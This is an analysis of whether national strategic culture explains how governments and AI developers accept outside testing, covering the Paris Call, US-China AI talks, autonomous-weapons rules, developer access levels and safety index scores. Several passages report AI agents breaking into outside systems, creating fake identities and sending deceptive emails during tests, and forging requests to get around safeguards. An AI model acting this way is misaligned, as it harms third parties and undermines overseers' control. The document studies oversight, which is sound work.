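India hosted the New Delhi summit, which drew delegates from more than 100 countries. The summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI and consisted largely of aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. Companies also made milder commitments than in Seoul, where developers had promised to define intolerable risks and not to release models that posed them. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised information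 about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and contexts.

Non-alignment could explain why India moved the summits away from catastrophic risks. Britain had made frontier risks the subject of the first summit with strong American support, and a country that avoids other blocs' agendas might want to replace them with its own. But India had signed the texts from both Bletchley and Seoul, and France, a NATO member, had made the same change a year earlier.

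India's development aims explain more of the detail. The organisers wanted "demonstrable impact" and held panels on using AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. Better testing in many languages is useful to India, whose constitution lists 22 official languages. The Indian government also announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and $20 billion in venture commitments. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of sovereignty, he was mainly concerned with who owns data and whether India could build its own systems. A forecaster who knew these priorities could have predicted much of what the declaration would include and omit.

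India's lack of a leading AI developer could have made it either more or less willing to support strict rules on frontier models. Such rules would have bound few if any Indian companies, so the government could have endorsed them with little harm to its own industry. But it also had little reason to devote its own summit to American and Chinese products. It would be easier to tell whether development or non-alignment matters most to India if an Indian company reached the frontier. A government concerned mainly with development would probably oppose any testing that delayed the company's products, whoever ran it, while one concerned mainly with non-alignment would probably accept testing by a body in which India had an equal say.

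The United States endorsed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, rejected global governance of AI, which shows how little the declaration required. At the same summit, Sam Altman, the head of the American company OpenAI, took the opposite position. He suggested creating an international body for AI similar to the IAEA, and such a body might one day send inspectors.

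### Ambiguity for advantage

Governments may also avoid taking sides because doing so benefits them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with significant technology of their own and enough freedom to deal with both the United States and China.

Tran notes that even developers can't fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular output, and that companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to disclose as little as possible. Regulators therefore depend on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran argues that if Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's claims, a third country with trusted institutions can gain influence by certifying systems for both.

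Such a country also doesn't know whose chips, models or standards will prevail. An early commitment could leave it with incompatible rules or cut it off from a supplier. Tran describes three responses: delaying a decision, siding with one power on selected issues, and mediating between the powers' different rules.

Comparing South Korea, Singapore and India challenges the cultural explanation. South Korea has been an American treaty ally since 1953, Singapore hosts American forces without a formal alliance, and India has a tradition of non-alignment. If all three keep their options open in much the same way, India's tradition isn't needed to explain why India does.

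A government that stays ambiguous to gain an advantage should commit once it is offered enough, or once it is clear whose standards will win, whereas one that avoids blocs on principle should be harder to persuade. India accepted some inspection in exchange for fuel in its 2008 nuclear deal, which favours Tran's explanation.

However, this theory can be as hard to refute as strategic culture. Tran could describe a government that refuses to sign as delaying, one that signs as selectively aligned, and one that signs with both sides as mediating. A useful forecast would have to specify the terms on which a particular government would stop hedging. It would also need to cover middle powers that committed early, because three countries chosen as examples of hedging can't show how common it is.

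### France and the Paris Call

France has a tradition of strategic autonomy, the belief that it should be able to decide and act without depending on a stronger ally. President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966, and the country built its own nuclear weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. President Emmanuel Macron applied the idea to AI in New Delhi, where he praised India and Europe for choosing independence. He also presented European investment in large language models as a counterweight to foreign companies.

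On November 9, 2026, Macron held an AI safety meeting, which many participants joined by video. It ended with the signing of the Paris Call. Official lists of the signers differ. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

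The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the same six governments as Canada and mentions the other three only as participants. The three may have signed later, since the Call stayed open, or Dutch officials may have listed everyone who attended. The discrepancy matters most for Britain, which had made the same choice as the United States at all four summits and would have broken with the United States by signing.

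Developers that signed agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agreed to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signers agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to work towards faster warnings about serious incidents.

The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company could keep this promise without changing its practices. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards in the Call, which gives foreign officials no access to laboratories. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties,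 according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

Strategic autonomy fits France's decision to write its own agreement and invite others to join, as well as the emphasis on national authorities. But it does not explain why Macron, who hosted a summit that played down catastrophic risks in February 2025, was seeking commitments on loss of control 21 months later. France's strategic tradition had not changed in that time. In between, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal, and American developers had become more willing to talk about outside evaluation. These events better explain the timing.

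The signers don't divide neatly by strategic culture either. Canada, the Netherlands and Norway are founding members of NATO, while Finland stayed out of military alliances until 2023 and Bahrain hosts an American naval base. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The French presidency did not list the leaders of China or India as attending, so an analyst shouldn't count those countries' missing signatures as refusals.

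### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

The Trump administration was negotiating with China while it rejected global rules. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements on trade, investment and better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Most of the known details on AI come from September.

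By the end of the Washington summit, both leaders had approved the incident channel that American officials had been proposing. China and the United States also agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Arab News reported, but the Chinese announcement kept "artificial intelligence".

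Finance and trade officials have run much of the US-China AI talks. The two sides held their first AI dialogue of the year in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Security officials' beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to what the two sides will agree to. The trade truce, which the two countries extended until January 10, 2027, may matter more, because either government could suspend the AI talks in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

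Public reports don't make clear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set it for the 27th. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In that opinion piece, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The announced plans covered testing but not verification. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Each government could learn how the other tests its own models, but neither would have to let the other run a test or check a result.

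Even the incident channel had important gaps. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash could all qualify, and different officials would deal with each. China might also not answer, as in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Whether officials answer after the first serious AI incident will be a clear test of compliance, though one that involves very little access.

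Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead in AI. If Chan is right, American interest in the dialogue should shrink when Chinese models catch up, even under the same administration, which a cultural explanation would not predict. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

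### China's support for the United Nations

Chinese officials have been much more consistent than American ones about who should govern AI. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

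This fits a non-aligning norm and the narrower prediction that such governments prefer bodies in which they have an equal say. It also suits China's interests, because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, where China often finds support, and because the United States has most of the leading developers that global rules would restrict.

China has so far been able to support the UN's work on AI without giving outsiders access to its systems. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but neither can inspect a laboratory. In the statements that Xinhua reported, Chinese officials neither offered nor ruled out letting UN evaluators test Chinese models before release or letting inspectors visit data centres. China already admits international chemical inspectors, so we cannot assume it would refuse UN AI inspectors.

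A newer policy could make access harder. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. Depending on the wording, a foreign evaluator might need a licence to receive the models that most need testing. Chinese officials were criticising American export controls at the same time. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions on China in November, days before the Shenzhen summit, so both governments were discussing shared risks while keeping technology from each other.

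Some Chinese experts favour rules that could eventually lead to outside scrutiny. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from American executives to slow AI development. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. In aviation, a UN agency audits how well governments oversee safety, and China takes part. An AI equivalent would examine Chinese regulators before any Chinese company, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept.

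### Weapons that choose their own targets

Strategic culture should predict governments' positions on military AI better than their positions on commercial models, because the officials who hold the relevant beliefs make many of the decisions about military AI themselves. Governments' positions can be compared most clearly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

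On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

American policy on autonomous weapons has changed with the administration, much as it did on the AI summits. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024, under Biden, and against one in 2025, under Trump.

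India's record does not fit the expectation that non-aligned countries will favour the UN. In December 2023, India, Russia and two other countries cast the only votes against the first of those resolutions, while most of the Non-Aligned Movement voted for it. Indian diplomats wanted the subject to stay in the Geneva forum, where any member can block a decision because the forum works by consensus. Pakistan, India's main rival, has campaigned for a ban since 2013. The two countries' different military prospects could explain this, since a ban would restrict the country with the larger budget for developing such weapons more. Russia, India and the United States under Trump have very different strategic traditions, but all had reason to think they could build these weapons and might need them.

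Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

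Human control over nuclear weapons is one of the few subjects on which the American position stayed the same after a change of president. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use these weapons. No commander wants a machine to start a war without permission, so a forecaster could have expected the two governments to agree on this without studying either country's traditions. A culturalist might still see a lasting belief in human command, shared by two very different countries. An agreement that let each side check the other's command systems would be a much harder test, and neither government has publicly proposed one.

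## Do American and European AI developers accept the same outside testing as their compatriots?

American AI developers accept very different amounts of outside testing, although they share a government and a strategic culture. By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, while Elon Musk's xAI had named no outside tester in its documentation for Grok 4.1. In the latest independent scoring, xAI scored closer to the French developer Mistral than to any other American developer.

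The table gives the highest level of access for which there is public evidence. None of the six developers has reached level 5.

| Developer | Highest level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | METR researchers received employee-level access in October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 4 | Agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026 |
| Google | 3 | Three outside evaluators tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before release (on record by June 3, 2026) |
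| Meta | 3 | Outside evaluators tested Muse Spark before release (on record by June 3, 2026) |
| xAI | 2, with a promise of 3 | Stanford University's safety scores for Grok 4.3 (May 31, 2026), and a federal testing agreement announced in May 2026 |
| Mistral | 2 | Stanford's safety scores for Mistral Large 3 (May 31, 2026) |

Most of the evidence up to June comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The index combines published documents with companies' answers to a survey. xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, so either may have allowed undisclosed tests.

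Mistral reached level 2 without doing much at level 1. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for deception or manipulation in the company's documentation for Mistral Large 3. Stanford researchers could still test the model because anyone can download it. It scored 0.67 out of 1 on their safety benchmark, compared with 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers had no score for Meta's Muse Spark, although Meta had let other outsiders test it before release.

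Even the developers at level 3 or above offer different terms. OpenAI and Google each gave at least one evaluator two to three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI and Meta supplied versions of their models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, while Google switched off its safety filters. Meta's outside tests ended before most of its own staff began using the model, and OpenAI's ended afterwards. The timing matters if a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

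### Who kept the Seoul promise?

All six developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did some Chinese companies. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how they would measure severe risks and which they would consider intolerable. All five American developers have published one, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral had not by June 2026.

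The promise required more of some companies than of others, which complicates the apparent national difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI started without one. Meta published its framework in February 2025, shortly before the deadline, and xAI published a draft the same month, so the promise probably affected at least their timing. Mistral also started without a framework and faced the same deadline, so its failure to meet it is the clearest breach among the six.

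The signatories' promise to hold back models whose risks exceeded their own thresholds was a much deeper commitment, because keeping it could make a company fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some of its binding promises with industry-wide recommendations that it did not commit to following alone.

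Culture could explain why four American companies retreated in the same way, but so could competition. The companies compete for the same customers, and some said that whether they paused would depend on what their competitors did. Downs and colleagues' account of treaties predicts this pattern without reference to culture, since the companies kept the promise that was easy to keep and weakened the harder one, which nobody enforced.

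### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to have them tested by independent outside evaluators. Developers should give evaluators enough time and access, including access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt from outside testing if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

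Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting in particular to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The five American developers gave three different answers to the same foreign request. American suspicion of foreign regulators might explain Meta's refusal, but not why the other four signed all or part of the code.

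Developers can sell in Europe without signing the code, so access to the European market doesn't explain the difference either. Meta still has to obey the act and may have to work harder to prove that it does. A company could reasonably prefer this to accepting the code's detailed promises.

Signing the code has also been a poor predictor of outside testing. Meta refused to sign, yet it used eight outside firms for testing and related work on Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, which looked for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular, which tested hacking ability. xAI and Mistral signed the chapter that requires outside evaluation, but the Future of Life Institute found no public record of such tests before the release of Grok 4.1 or Mistral Large 3. They may still have complied with the code, either by qualifying for an exemption or by keeping the tests private. Meta's testers were not all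 clearly independent, since Meta bought 49% of one of them, Scale AI, in 2025.

### Government testers in Washington and London

American developers promised outside tests well before the Seoul summit. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included testing their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Wang and colleagues found that companies carried out such pledges very unevenly.

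Government institutes now do some of this testing. The US Commerce Department's testers examined GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5.5 for hacking ability. AISI tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misaligned behaviour as well, with access to the model's written reasoning.

AISI belongs to a foreign government, so these tests are closer to international inspection than anything the Commerce Department does. Culture could play a role, because Britain and the United States have shared secrets for decades, and a Chinese institute would probably not have been given the same access. But the alliance alone doesn't explain which companies took part. Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, while the Future of Life Institute recorded no AISI test of the flagship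 models from Meta or xAI.

Accepting outside tests can also be risky for a developer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. In a separate test, a configuration error by Irregular gave a Meta model unintended internet access, and the model broke into another company's service. Such cases may make executives more cautious about outside testers of any nationality.

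### The June order

President Trump signed the order on early federal access to AI models on June 2, 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, he had postponed a ceremony planned for May 21 because of concerns that the original version would make American companies less competitive.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government first uses classified tests to measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days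 therefore end before this limited release, and the public may have to wait longer.

The order is narrower than the testing some developers already accepted. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model unusually good at helping with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not necessarily qualify. The order also appears to leave out open-weight models. According to Nolan, the framework companies agreed to in August covers closed models, although smaller developers were unsure whether they could submit open ones. Mistral, which publishes the parameters of many of its models, might be left out even if it wanted to take part.

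OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta attended the August meeting and agreed to the framework. Meta had not been among the companies named in the Commerce Department's May announcement. The reviews could inconvenience developers, because the government would reportedly hold a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's employees.

These reviews may not be entirely voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of the summer, the Commerce Department used export control powers to require Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security. Similar restrictions later affected OpenAI's Sol model. Developers that saw this happen have a strong commercial reason to ask the government to review a product before they launch it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours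 free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", although the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

### The September accord and its deadlines

Under the White House accord of September 29, companies mostly supervise themselves and hire outsiders to check the results, whereas under the June order federal officials examine a model. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Crowell & Moring judged that the administration had apparently gone in the opposite direction from its June order, and noted that Trump called the new approach "self-policing".

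According to Business Standard, the accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to stop the models from entering other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

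Stan reported that the signatories have until December 31, 2026 to hire auditors, form the internal teams and announce a timetable for the technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but each company sets its own standards.

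These deadlines will help test whether American developers behave alike. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all hire auditors on time, the five American developers in this comparison will offer roughly similar access, at least on paper. But they will have done so within three months of a public ceremony with the president, which would be better evidence of political pressure than of a shared culture. If only some of the four hire auditors on time, national culture won't explain why they did.

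### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could ask staff how the company uses its unreleased models and whether employees overlooked a warning during training. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can test how it responds, but can't easily learn these things.

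OpenAI at least partly matched Anthropic's offer. By early December, no comparable arrangement at Google, Meta or xAI was public, although all three operate under the same federal government and could see Anthropic's example.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot assessment that involved more developers. It examined the risk that AI agents used within a developer might operate outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. xAI did not, but METR may not have asked it to.

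Anthropic has also let METR criticise its work in public. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers AI-driven research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. It tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz likewise wrote that METR accepted the conclusion but questioned the method.

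Anthropic gave outsiders material that made it look worse, which is much better evidence that it accepts outside testing than a signature would be. It had done something similar before. After reviewing part of an earlier risk report in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

However, the company still decides much of what readers see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this process, and METR acknowledged that the public version lacked some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk.

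### How much does nationality explain?

The Future of Life Institute's scores for nine AI developers can be used to compare differences within countries with differences between them. The institute assessed the developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each developer's overall grade. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

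| Country | Developers | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.78 | 0.65 (xAI) | 2.66 (Anthropic) |
| China | 3 | 0.74 | 0.47 (DeepSeek) | 0.88 (Z.ai) |
| France | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 (Mistral) | 0.33 (Mistral) |

OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. On average, American developers differ from each other by 1.00 point and from Mistral by 1.45. Nationality therefore seems to matter somewhat, but a forecast based only on nationality would still be badly wrong for several American developers.

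With so few developers, even the apparent national difference may be due to chance. If nationality had no influence, the only European among these six would still score lowest one time in six. Across all nine developers, country accounts for about 53% of the variation in scores. Random groups of five, three and one would account for 25% on average. If country made no difference, the chance of a figure of 53% or higher would be about 10%, according to a standard statistical test.

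Google DeepMind's classification is also uncertain, because it has an American owner but its headquarters are in London. Counting it as European would reduce the gap between the American and European averages from 1.45 to 0.56, so the gap is weak evidence of a national difference.

Mistral is also smaller than the American developers, its models are less capable, and outsiders can download many of them. A company with less dangerous models has less reason to pay for tests before release. Mistral's low score could reflect French culture, limited resources or its business model, and one French company is not enough evidence to tell which, or to draw conclusions about Europe.

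The scores also changed too quickly for culture to be a good explanation. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10. By July 2026, xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32. Two new indicators and a new reviewer may have caused some of the change, but most of the method stayed the same. A change in American culture would not easily explain why two American companies moved in opposite directions.

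These scores are only a rough measure of acceptance. Companies earn points for publishing information and for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and the institute could not independently verify their claims. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant because they cover outside testing directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and Mistral an F. The American companies still differ widely on these grades.

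A developer's cooperation can also depend on who requests it. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. This exercise alone would place Anthropic with xAI and Mistral, which scored lowest of the six on the safety index.

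### Do they all share one tradition?

A culturalist could reply that these differences are small compared with what the companies have in common. All of them work within a tradition of voluntary, company-led oversight, in which developers design most of the tests, choose many of the testers and negotiate what the public learns. Both the Biden administration in 2023 and the Trump administration in 2026 supported this tradition by asking for voluntary commitments. On this view, culture determines what kinds of oversight a country considers, and each company then chooses among them.

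A forecaster can't use this reply to predict which American company will admit an evaluator, because they all share a tradition, so the prediction would be the same for each.

Mistral does not fit well with the claim that national culture predicts whether developers accept outside testing. It is based in the European Union, which has chosen binding rules for AI, yet there is less public evidence of outside testing at Mistral than at most of its American competitors. Mistral may be following the habits of an international technology industry, but then the industry's culture would explain its conduct, and its French nationality would no longer predict it.

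This tradition also may not count as strategic culture. A preference for voluntary regulation is a belief about how government should deal with business. Someone could hold it whether they saw the world as dangerous or peaceful, and American governments have applied similar ideas to industries that have little to do with security. Connecting it to strategic culture would require evidence that officials chose voluntary testing because of their beliefs about foreign threats. The June order offers some evidence, since it presents light regulation as a way to keep American AI ahead and protect national security, but concern for the companies' profits could have produced the same policy.

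The American tradition is already changing. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor the necessary documents without redactions and publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. American developers differed widely in how well they kept voluntary promises. If they comply about equally well with the law, the legal duty will explain that better than a tradition they shared all along.

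## Do Chinese AI developers accept less outside testing, and is culture the reason?

Chinese AI developers publish fewer safety results than the leading American developers, but they accept a good deal of testing by their own government and its research institutes. No Chinese developer is widely known to have let a foreign evaluator test an unreleased model or work inside the company. Suspicion of American rules could help explain the lack of foreign testing, but it is a much poorer explanation of why these companies also tell the Chinese public so little.

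### What a count of 857 releases measures

The most detailed evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). The Indian Express reported that 31 of these models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result specific to that model, and that only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had safety information too general to count.

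SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model. Results could cover harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). A company's general statement that it had tested a model did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but Arab48 pointed out in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) that describing a policy is different from publishing a result for a particular release.

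The count therefore measures what developers publish, which is level 1 on the scale of access. It includes companies' tests of their own systems and excludes any test whose result stayed private, no matter who ran it.

The percentage also depends on how many versions of a model a company releases. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's result to its smaller versions, so a company that published a thorough report on its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without reports would score 10%. A company that published the same report but released only the flagship would score 100%, although readers would learn the same amount from both. The 857 also include 116 research models not meant for products. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies, because they name and divide their releases differently.

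That warning also applies to comparisons between countries. SemiAnalysis gave no matching American figure, so its count can't show whether 3.6% is low by American standards. The share is much higher when companies are counted instead of releases. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast about a two-week visit in July 2026, host Nathan Labenz put the number of companies publishing safety evaluations at five out of ten.

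A narrower finding is better evidence of a national difference. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on such dangers for several of their flagship models.

### Promises in Seoul and Shanghai

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the Chinese signatories never published the safety frameworks they had promised. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that the Future of Life Institute had found no public framework at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba by December 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed at Seoul, so Z.ai was the only one of the three breaking a promise, and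 Mistral broke the same one.

Labenz guessed that Chinese companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, and that a company publishing its own might seem to be overstepping. This cultural explanation is plausible, but it isn't about strategic culture, which concerns how a country should deal with foreign threats rather than how businesses should behave towards the state. It also doesn't explain Mistral's identical failure.

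Chinese companies have made separate promises at home. An industry alliance issued safety commitments in December 2024, and a broader version followed in Shanghai in July 2025. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) printed the text, which has seven commitments. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, to attack their own models in tests before releasing or updating them, and to disclose their safety practices and each model's functions, limits and possible risks.

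The seven commitments do not include publishing test results or letting outsiders run the tests. A company could keep all seven and still have every one of its releases among SemiAnalysis's 813. The low count is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies break their word. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that led the work, said it would help put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing.

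The nine companies also differ from one another. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, and *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described the company as making a billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. DeepSeek had the lowest Chinese score on the Future of Life Institute's latest index, yet in September it disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. El Balad reported that Alibaba and Z.ai have begun setting up in-house safety evaluation teams.

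Still, the three Chinese developers on that index score within 0.41 points of each other, while the five American developers' scores span 2.01 points. A national factor may explain why the Chinese scores are so close. It could be culture, but the companies also share a regulator.

### What the Chinese state inspects

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some security assessments and filings come before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data, how workers labelled it, and the algorithms. According to The Cognitive Revolution, provincial officials review a service before national officials do, and some companies are in touch with the regulator weekly or even daily.

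The regulator has used this power to delay products. The Standard reported that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, and that several major launches followed once the rules took effect that August. American federal reviews before release are still formally voluntary. An earlier episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Chinese AI*, described China's requirements for consumer products as stronger than any American requirement, but roughly equal to what the leading American companies were doing by choice.

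A Chinese developer with a public chatbot has therefore accepted outside scrutiny before launch, which is level 3. But the law required this, so it is weak evidence of what the developer would have done voluntarily. The reviewers also mostly look for different things than METR or Britain's AISI do.

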